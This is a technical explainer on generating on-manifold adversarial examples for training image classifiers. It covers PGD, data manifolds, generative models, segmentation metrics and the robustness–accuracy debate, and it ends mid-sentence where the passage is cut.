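# Generating On-Manifold Adversarial Examples for Training

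## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and generative models

An adversarial example is an input chosen, usually by computer search, because a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In computer vision, the best-known kind is a photograph with added pixel noise that changes the model's answer but is too faint for a person to notice. A camera would almost never record such noise. Another approach is to use a generative model (a network that produces new images) to create realistic images, search them for ones that the target model (the model being tested) gets wrong, and add those to the target model's training data.

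The first adversarial examples were made with pixel noise. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled a picture by moving each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. They explained that if a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the output by εmn. An ordinary photograph has more than a hundred thousand inputs, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large shift in the output.

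### Adversarial training and PGD

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Adversarial training keeps the average but takes it over the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem. For a training set of N images it reads:

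$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th image and yᵢ is its label. The set 𝒮 contains the permitted changes δᵢ, usually those that alter no pixel value by more than ε. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the resulting images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update on an image x with label y:

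$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the gradient's magnitude, α sets the step size, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a limit of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes. Suppose three pixels have brightness 100, 200 and 3 on the 0–255 scale, and the loss gradient at them is 0.7, −0.02 and −0.4. With these settings, the first step gives 102, 198 and 1. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is far weaker. If the signs stay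 the same, the next step gives 104, 196 and −1, and the −1 is raised to 0, the minimum brightness. After four steps the pixels are at 108, 192 and 0. A fifth step would take the first two to 110 and 190, outside the limit of 8, so the projection returns them to 108 and 192, where they stay unless a gradient changes sign.

To test whether PGD is a strong enough attack to train against, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly and conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better.

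The label y stays fixed throughout the inner search. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to asking a human to label new points, except that a rule replaces the human and copies the label of the nearest known point. This rule is safe when no pixel moves by more than 8/255. It can fail for larger and more natural changes, which causes much of the difficulty in generating realistic adversarial examples.

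### The data manifold

The data manifold is the thin, low-dimensional set of natural inputs inside the space of all possible inputs, and the manifold hypothesis holds that real data generally have such a shape. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like television static, and handwritten characters occupy very little of it. They differ from one another in slant, stroke thickness, loop size and a few other ways. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that certain background pixels are always black in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. An image with a grey speck in one of those pixels is off the manifold, however well drawn the digit is.

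The manifold's geometry can be described exactly for an artificial dataset such as dSprites, which *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses as a test case. Each picture shows a square, an ellipse or a heart, and only its scale, rotation and two position coordinates change. For a given shape, these four numbers determine all 4,096 pixel values, and moving along the manifold means changing them. Each shape has its own separate sheet, so changing these numbers never turns a heart into a square. The sheets are also curved: the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images looks like a double exposure and, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes, is not a natural image.

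Nobody knows the underlying variables that determine how photographs vary, so researchers estimate their number from the distances between neighbouring images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has between 26 and 43 intrinsic dimensions, compared with 150,528 pixel values per image. For MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the estimate is 7 to 13.

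These figures are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight estimators on photographs of a sculpted face that varied only in camera position (two numbers) and lighting (one). The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. Pope and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis controversial, and Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argues that image data lie on several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions. Finding on-manifold adversarial examples requires a way to move from one realistic image to another without passing through random noise, but it does not require knowing the exact dimension.

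### On-manifold and off-manifold examples

An off-manifold adversarial example fools the model by leaving the set of natural inputs, typically through pixel noise; Stutz and colleagues measured ordinary PGD examples and found that they do leave it. An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic input that the model gets wrong although its true label has not changed. Their formal definition has two conditions. For an image with label y, a changed version x̃ counts if the classifier f errs, and if y is still the most probable label under the true data distribution p:

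$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x}) > p(y'\mid\tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

The second condition separates classifier mistakes from mislabeled examples. For example, a handwritten 5 turns into a 6 as its lower curve gradually closes. While the drawing is still more likely a 5, a classifier that labels it "6" has made a mistake worth training on. Once it is more likely a 6, that label is correct, and the supposed adversarial example is a 6 with the wrong label.

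In pixel attacks, the small limit ε keeps the image's true label from changing. A pixel limit cannot do this for on-manifold examples, because thickening every stroke of a 5 changes many pixels by a large amount and leaves it a 5, while closing one gap changes few pixels and may turn it into a 6. An adversarial example that does not have to stay within a small pixel distance of an original is called unrestricted. Many on-manifold examples are unrestricted, but an unrestricted example need not be realistic.

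On simple synthetic data, an attack can be guaranteed to preserve the true label. The classes in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) are concentric spheres, so an attack that keeps a point's distance from the centre constant can never change its class. Photographs have no such rule, and definitions meant to supply one have problems. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) defines the manifold of a class as every image that a perfect classifier would assign to it. Taken literally, this includes a 5 covered in faint noise, since it is still a 5, so the definition guarantees the correct label but not a realistic image.

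Nobody has a perfect classifier or the true distribution p, so experimenters approximate the manifold with a generative model. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) does this with two of the generator types below. "On-manifold" in an experimental result therefore usually means "among the images this generator can produce", a set that differs from the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues admit that some of their examples, including a misshapen letter A, are strictly speaking not on the true manifold.

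### How a generator turns a latent code into an image

A latent code is the vector or noise array from which a generative model produces an image. An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into a code z and a decoder that rebuilds the image from z. *Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains that if the code has d numbers, every pixel is a function of those d numbers, so the decoder's outputs form a d-dimensional surface in pixel space. A small change to z moves the image along that surface.

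A plain autoencoder can leave gaps between the codes it has learned, and a code from a gap may decode to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a penalty that pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so a code sampled from that distribution has a good chance of decoding to something plausible.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and a second network, the discriminator D, outputs the probability that an image is real. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives the usual objective:

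$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between updating D to better tell real images from generated ones and updating G to make them harder to tell apart. Ideally, training converges to a point where generated images have the same distribution as real ones and D outputs one half for every image. The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest between D and G, not to adversarial examples. BigGAN, which Pope and colleagues used to check their estimates, turns 128 numbers into a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 values.

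A standard GAN has no encoder, so an adversarial search that starts from a particular photograph must first find a latent code that reproduces it. GANs can also miss whole regions of the data, and the search cannot find failures on images that the generator never makes.

Diffusion models build the image gradually. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, begin with a fixed recipe for ruining an image. At step t the noisy version is

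$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random Gaussian noise, and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the thousandth, when only noise remains. Training takes an image, a random t and a fresh draw of noise, mixes them by the formula, and teaches a network to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little new noise, a thousand times over.

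That is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, reckoned about 20 hours for 50,000 tiny images on a graphics card with which a GAN needed less than a minute. Their alternative sampler, DDIM, uses the same trained network, leaves out the new random noise and skips most of the steps. From the noisy image and the predicted noise ε̂ it first estimates the clean image, then mixes the same predicted noise back in at the next, lower level:

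$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

At a step where ᾱ = 0.36, a pixel with value 1.1 and predicted noise 1.0 has a clean estimate of (1.1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.5. If ᾱ is 0.64 at the next step, the pixel's new value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. Further steps bring the pixel towards the clean estimate, which stays at 0.5 unless later noise predictions change it.

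When a diffusion model samples deterministically, as in DDIM, the starting noise alone determines the final image, so it acts as a latent code. Running the sampler backwards (DDIM inversion) can find the noise that reproduces a given image. A GAN's short latent code confines its output to a low-dimensional surface, but the diffusion code has as many numbers as the image. Only the learned denoising keeps the diffusion model's output realistic, and it is reliable only for noise that resembles the noise used in training.

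Most large image generators today reduce computation by combining diffusion with an autoencoder. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach, called latent diffusion, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder first shrinks the image, for instance from 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64. The diffusion process runs on the small grid, and a decoder expands the result in a single pass. Text prompts or semantic maps (pictures that mark which region is road, which is sky) can steer the denoising. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes the autoencoder's reconstruction quality as an upper bound on the quality of the whole system's images. Fine texture that the autoencoder loses cannot be recovered, which is a concern when the label depends on that texture.

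To make images follow a prompt c more closely, samplers use guidance. The older version, classifier guidance, adds the gradient of a separate classifier to each denoising step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did away with the classifier. They trained one network both with the prompt and, on a random share of examples, without it, and at sampling time combined its two noise predictions:

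$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

With w = 0 this is the ordinary prompted model. Raising w exaggerates the prompt's effect, which gives cleaner, more typical images but less variety. Many papers instead quote a guidance scale equal to 1 + w, where 0 ignores the prompt and 1 is the ordinary prompted model (*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, 2026). Ho and Salimans also noticed that following a classifier's gradient while sampling looks much like an adversarial attack on that classifier, which made them suspicious of the method. Adversarial guidance deliberately attacks the target model this way, using the gradient of its loss.

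Their suspicion concerned the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for generators. To compute it, one feeds a set of real and a set of generated images through Inception, a pretrained classifier, records the internal features, and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

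A lower FID is better. FID is computed from a classifier's features, so images shaped by classifier gradients might score well without being realistic. The score also depends on the reference images. The CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. FID compares whole sets of images, so a good score does not guarantee that any single image is realistic or has the right label.

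### Segmentation masks and how to score them

A segmentation model assigns a class to each pixel, whereas a classifier assigns one to the whole image. For an image of height H and width W with M possible classes, the model outputs an H × W × M block of scores, and the highest score at each pixel decides that pixel's class, such as tumour or background. The correct answer is a mask of the same height and width. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, write the training loss as the average classification loss over all H × W pixels.

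Intersection over union (IoU) and Dice both measure how well a predicted mask overlaps the true one. IoU divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one. Dice divides twice the number of shared pixels by the sum of the two mask sizes. Suppose the object is a 2 by 2 square in a 4 by 4 image, and the model marks three of its four pixels plus one pixel outside. The masks share 3 pixels and together cover 5, so IoU is 3/5 = 0.60, and Dice is 2 × 3/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages IoU over the classes. The background here has 11 shared pixels out of 13, an IoU of 0.85, so mIoU is 0.72. Dice is always at least as high as IoU for the same mask, so Dice from one study can't be compared directly with IoU from another.

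Suppose a generator redraws this image with the square one column further right, and we keep the old mask. Two object pixels are now labelled "background", and two background pixels are labelled "object". A model that segments the new image perfectly gets an IoU of 2/6, or 0.33. Training on the new image with the old mask pushes the model away from the right answer at a quarter of the pixels.

Adversarial search makes this problem worse because it selects for high loss. A model that gives 99% probability to the correct class has a loss of about 0.01 on a correctly labelled pixel and 4.6 on a mislabelled one. Over the shifted image, the average is about 1.16, more than a hundred times the loss with correct labels. The search therefore treats the model's correct prediction as a serious failure and adds the image to the training set. An unguided generator produces some mislabelled pairs by accident,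 but a search for high loss will favour them unless something keeps the labels correct.

### Two goals to keep apart

People train on adversarial examples for two reasons: to make a model more accurate on new natural data, such as unaltered images from another hospital or in different weather, and to make it resist attackers who deliberately alter the input to cause an error. Testing accuracy requires fresh, unaltered images, while testing resistance requires attacking the finished model within a stated limit.

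Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with their one-step attack cut the error on ordinary MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On attacked digits, the error of the same kind of model fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Neither improvement could have been worked out from the other, and the two don't always occur together. Stutz and colleagues list reduced accuracy among the known drawbacks of ordinary adversarial training.

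Classifiers are still much less accurate on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with 50 million diffusion-generated images, gets 95.13% of ordinary test images right and 72.03% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. On ImageNet, with half that limit, their figures are around 76% and 56%.

Measured robustness also depends heavily on the strength of the attack. When Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained street-scene segmentation model for 100 steps, its mIoU dropped to nearly zero. Any claim of robustness must therefore include the attack used, its perturbation limit and its number of steps. A higher mIoU on ordinary test images does not establish robustness.

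## What training on and off the manifold can each improve

The idea of training on on-manifold adversarial examples goes back to experiments by Stutz and colleagues, who wanted to settle whether a model can be both accurate and robust. They used small pictures of letters, clothes and faces, and classifiers that are tiny by current standards. They concluded that pixel attacks and on-manifold attacks find different mistakes, so training on one kind of example does little to protect against the other. A case with only two input numbers shows how this can happen.

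### A toy example

Suppose every natural input is either (1, 0), with label +1, or (−1, 0), with label −1. The classifier computes x₁ + 10x₂ and outputs its sign, which is correct for both points. If an attacker lowers x₂ by 0.11 at the first point, the score drops from 1 to 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and the answer flips. To flip it by changing only x₁, the attacker would have to move the point by more than 1, past the midpoint between the classes.

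In a linear classifier, each training update changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Natural inputs always have x₂ = 0, so the weight of 10 on x₂ stays at 10 however many of them we add. The weight on x₁ may grow as the model becomes more confident, which helps a little. At a weight of 5, flipping the prediction takes a shift in x₂ of just over 0.5. Training on attacked inputs can push the weight on x₂ towards 0, where x₂ would be harmless. For example, the input (1, −0.11) with label +1 lowers this weight, and so does its mirror image, (−1, 0.11) with label −1.

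Lowering that weight does not improve accuracy on natural inputs, but correcting a different fault can. Suppose that natural inputs can lie anywhere along the horizontal axis, with positive x₁ meaning +1, and that the classifier outputs +1 only if its score exceeds 0.5. It then misclassifies the natural input (0.3, 0). A search along the axis finds this mistake, and training on it moves the threshold, which improves accuracy on new data but leaves the weight of 10 unchanged.

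### Measuring how far pixel attacks leave the manifold

Testing whether attacks on real classifiers resemble the shift in x₂ requires a dataset with a known manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele built one, called FONTS, and describe it in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 Google fonts and applied 112 random combinations of shift, shear, scaling and rotation to each letter in each font, producing 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. The font, the letter and six transformation numbers determine every pixel. The drawing procedure is differentiable, so gradients can pass from the classifier back to the six numbers.

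They also used EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, shrunk to 56 by 48 pixels and sorted into male and female). For these three they approximated the manifold with VAE-GANs, which add a GAN's discriminator to a VAE. To keep the labels correct, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, since a generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s.

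The pixel attack was a 40-step version of PGD with a limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. For each successful attack on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest image on the manifold by adjusting the six numbers while keeping the font and letter fixed. The nearest image was almost always the original test image. The attacked image was therefore as far from the manifold as from its starting point, so it had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. (A perturbation of length ℓ that leaves a flat surface at 45 degrees ends only 0.71ℓ away from it.) On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours and found the same result. Their on-manifold examples lay closer to this approximation than the PGD examples did.

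Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. After successful training, the expected loss g is close to zero all along the manifold near an image x, so moving to a neighbouring natural image x′ hardly changes it:

$$0 = g(x') - g(x) \approx \nabla g(x)\cdot(x'-x)$$

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to every direction along the manifold, so an attack that follows it leaves the manifold. In the toy example, the gradient of the score is (1, 10), about 84 degrees from the axis on which the data lie. The argument assumes that the loss is flat along the manifold, so it fails near the natural images that the model gets wrong.

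The measured right angle shows that PGD examples are not realistic variations of the letter, but it doesn't show that PGD moves perpendicular to the surface any more than random noise would. In a space of 784 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 6/784 of its squared length along a six-dimensional surface, so it would also be at about 85 degrees to the surface.

### On-manifold errors, test errors and the training gain

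Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked them all. Test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell with more training images. The success rate of PGD barely changed, except on classifiers that had been adversarially trained. On plain fully connected networks, it stayed close to 100% whatever the test error. The link between on-manifold errors and test error was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs' examples were not close enough to the classifiers' real mistakes.

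"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, or accuracy on new data. A test set is a sample of natural images, so a model's mistakes on it should be of the same kind as on-manifold adversarial examples. If so, training on those examples should reduce test error. The paper's on-manifold adversarial training keeps the min-max formula but runs the inner search over latent codes near each training image's own code.

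The benefit of on-manifold training depended on the generator. Test error on FONTS fell substantially with the true manifold, especially with few training images, and a learned VAE-GAN preserved the gain. The gain was smaller but clear on EMNIST, and it shrank further on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, which are harder for a VAE-GAN to imitate.

Two further experiments help explain this. In the first, the experimenters dropped the generator and searched for the worst shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each real training image. This restored the gain on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so poor generated images had been the obstacle. It also did better than applying the same transformations at random, so the search itself helped. In the second, which Stutz and colleagues report in the supplement, a single VAE-GAN covered all the classes. Even with the latent search limit cut from 0.3 to 0.1, some images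 crossed into another class while keeping their old label. These wrong labels more than cancelled the benefit, and test accuracy on FONTS and EMNIST was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

On-manifold training left the classifiers as easy to fool with PGD as before, as the toy example would suggest.

### Errors too rare for a test set

A model can make no errors on a large test set and still have many on-manifold adversarial examples, so these examples are not just test errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a retitled version of *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a network on 50 million points to distinguish two spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They then ran PGD from random points, returning to the sphere after every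 step, and found errors on the manifold. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was only 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how such errors can hide. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which after a rotation of the input z has the equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

The network makes no errors only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1, because otherwise the ellipsoid doesn't fit between the spheres. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range. If one coefficient is 1.1, the point on the inner sphere that lies along its axis scores 1.1 and gets the wrong label. But a random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high and too low average out. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.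 With an unlimited supply of training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary and the adversarial examples disappeared.

They also proved, for this dataset, a limit on how far errors can be from typical points, whatever the model. If a fraction μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

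where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives 4.75/22.4 ≈ 0.21. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance to them. The networks they trained came close to this limit, so on the spheres the only way to become much more robust is to become far more accurate.

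The limit does not apply to photographs or even to digits. Spheres vary equally in all directions, whereas MNIST images vary mostly along a few. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Such a network could therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

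The spheres example qualifies the claim that on-manifold robustness is the same as generalisation. A search can find natural inputs that the model gets wrong but that almost never occur, and removing these errors would leave measured accuracy unchanged. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formalises a related distinction between how much of the data manifold lies close to a failure and whether a particular attack can reach that failure.

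### Each kind of training against each kind of attack

Xiao and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tested whether the two kinds of mistake are also separate on harder images. They trained classifiers in the ordinary way, on PGD examples, or on examples found by searching a generator's latent space, then attacked each classifier with both PGD and the latent-space search. The generator was a VAE that takes the class as an extra input, except on ImageNet, where they followed an earlier method in using StyleGAN, a much stronger GAN. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

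| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | PGD examples | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | Latent examples | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent examples | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.26 | 7.31 | 0.34 |
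| CIFAR-100 | PGD examples | 50.85 | 27.27 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent examples | 45.21 | 1.21 | 10.75 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | PGD examples | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| ImageNet | Latent examples | 78.10 | 0.03 | 27.53 |

On all four datasets, each kind of training helps mostly against its own attack. After latent training, accuracy under PGD is at most 3.21%, and on three of the datasets it is slightly lower than after ordinary training. Training on both kinds of example gives some protection against both attacks.

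The first column supports the finding that the accuracy gain depends on the generator. Latent training raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points with StyleGAN, but with the VAE it lowered accuracy by nearly 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues report that the VAE was too weak for CIFAR-10 and that even small changes to its codes produced blurred images. Training a classifier on blurred images is unlikely to improve its accuracy on sharp ones.

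They also claim that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold attacks. The table supports this only in part. Against ordinarily trained classifiers, PGD succeeded more often on MNIST and slightly more often on ImageNet. The latent attack always succeeded more often against PGD-trained classifiers, but those had been trained to resist PGD. The limits on the two attacks also can't be compared directly, because a change of 0.1 in a latent code and a change of 8/255 in a pixel are measured in different units.

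Xiao and colleagues' other experiment avoids the problem of units by keeping both attacks in pixel space. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of a class's training images are the independent directions in which those images vary, and the eigenvalues are the variance along each direction. The high-variance directions form a flat approximation to the manifold, and the low-variance directions point away from it. Xiao and colleagues confined attacks of equal length to one group or the other. Attacks along the 500 highest-variance directions reduced an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 12%, and attacks along the 500 lowest reduced it to 22%. An attack that could use all 3,072 directions reduced it to 5.27%.

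Perturbations along the directions in which natural images vary most did more damage than others of equal length. This seems to conflict with the argument that leaving the manifold is the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier. But 500 directions are far more than the few dozen dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet. Adding a smooth, high-variance pattern to a photograph of a dog does not usually produce another plausible photograph of a dog, so many of these attacks were probably not strictly on-manifold.

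Training on attacks confined to the top 100 high-variance directions gave the best CIFAR-10 test accuracy, 96.17%, a modest gain over ordinary training. Training in low-variance directions never beat ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, training in the top 100 directions only matched ordinary training. Confining the training attacks to high-variance directions did not improve robustness to an unconfined attack.

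Xiao and colleagues explain why PGD training neglects the manifold with a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. The classifier learns the cloud's mean and its variance λ in each direction, and its loss grows with the squared distance from the mean divided by λ. A shift of fixed length therefore raises the loss most where λ is smallest, which is off the manifold. For a slightly modified form of adversarial training they solve exactly for the variance λ′ that the classifier learns:

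$$\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{L\lambda}}$$

Here L is a constant that gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. The learned variance is 2% above its true value in a direction where Lλ = 100, and 2.6 times its true value where Lλ = 1. PGD training thus makes the classifier tolerate variation mainly in directions where natural data hardly vary. If the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, latent training multiplies every variance along it by the same factor and adds none outside it. In the images that the two attacks produced on MNIST and CIFAR-10, PGD training likewise increased the smallest variances and latent training the largest.

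### Do robustness and accuracy conflict?

In the table above, PGD training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 11 points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a drop can be unavoidable, and they construct a dataset on which it is. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d other, weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

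When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone is nearly useless, but their average has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, which makes a classifier that relies on the average wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists this attack, because that feature is ±1 and a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, but its accuracy is at most 95%.

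No cleverer classifier escapes. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. An input whose strong feature is correct then looks like an input from the opposite class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of natural data. A classifier that is 99% accurate can make mistakes on at most 1% of all inputs, which is a fifth of that 5%, so it gets at least four in five of them right. Getting them right means trusting the weak features over the strong one, and under attack this produces the wrong answer. In general, a classifier with error rate δ has accuracy under attack of at most

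$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so 99% accuracy on ordinary data allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack changes the true label. Under their definition, an adversarial example must still be most likely to belong to its original class. Suppose that y = +1 and the attack has moved the average of the weak features to −0.03. The strong feature, if correct, favours +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak features favour −1 by e¹⁸ to 1, or about 66 million to 1. An input with these values almost certainly belongs to class −1, so a classifier that predicts −1 is right. Stutz and colleagues also give a simpler case, in which one class sits at 0 and the other at ε. No classifier can withstand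 shifts of size ε in this case, but a shifted point has become a member of the other class.

The disagreement is about what determines an example's true label. Stutz and colleagues use the data distribution, though they concede that another definition may lead to another conclusion. Tsipras and colleagues use the class of the original input. Someone defending a real system has reason to prefer the latter definition, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an attacker adds faint noise, whatever any distribution implies. The distributional definition also assigns no label to most PGD examples, because they lie where natural images have zero probability. The objection weakens the constructed dataset as evidence about photographs, but it does not show that photographs are free of the conflict.

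The experimental evidence is easier to reconcile. When Tsipras and colleagues varied the amount of training data, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy with few images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it with many. Stutz and colleagues found that on FONTS, adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when it had about 1.5 to 2 times as many images. They think it needs the extra images because the classifier has to learn the noise patterns as well as the actual task. These findings are compatible because the first study compares the two methods on equal amounts of data, while the second gives adversarial training more. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Huang, Chen and Lin trained with 50 million generated images suggests that extra data also helps on photographs.

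*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones failed under smaller perturbations. On its fitted curve, the pixel change needed to make a classifier fail drops from 0.033 at 70% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. Stutz and colleagues reply that these classifiers also differ in architecture and training method. In their own experiments they varied only the number of training images, and better accuracy did not make the classifier less robust. That is a cleaner test of whether accuracy itself reduces robustness, though on much simpler images. Researchers are still working on the trade-off, for instance in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) and *Robust Alignment* (2026).

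The dispute matters less to someone who only wants better accuracy on new natural images. On-manifold training does not teach the classifier to ignore faint noise, so it does not have to give up accuracy for that ability. Its risks are that the generated images may be poor or wrongly labeled.

### How much of image space a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the off-manifold weakness by estimating the size of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, for instance every possible input that it calls "cat" with more than 90% probability. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the samples and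 compare it with that of real images of the class.

One of their measures is the participation ratio, computed from the variances λⱼ along the independent directions of the samples:

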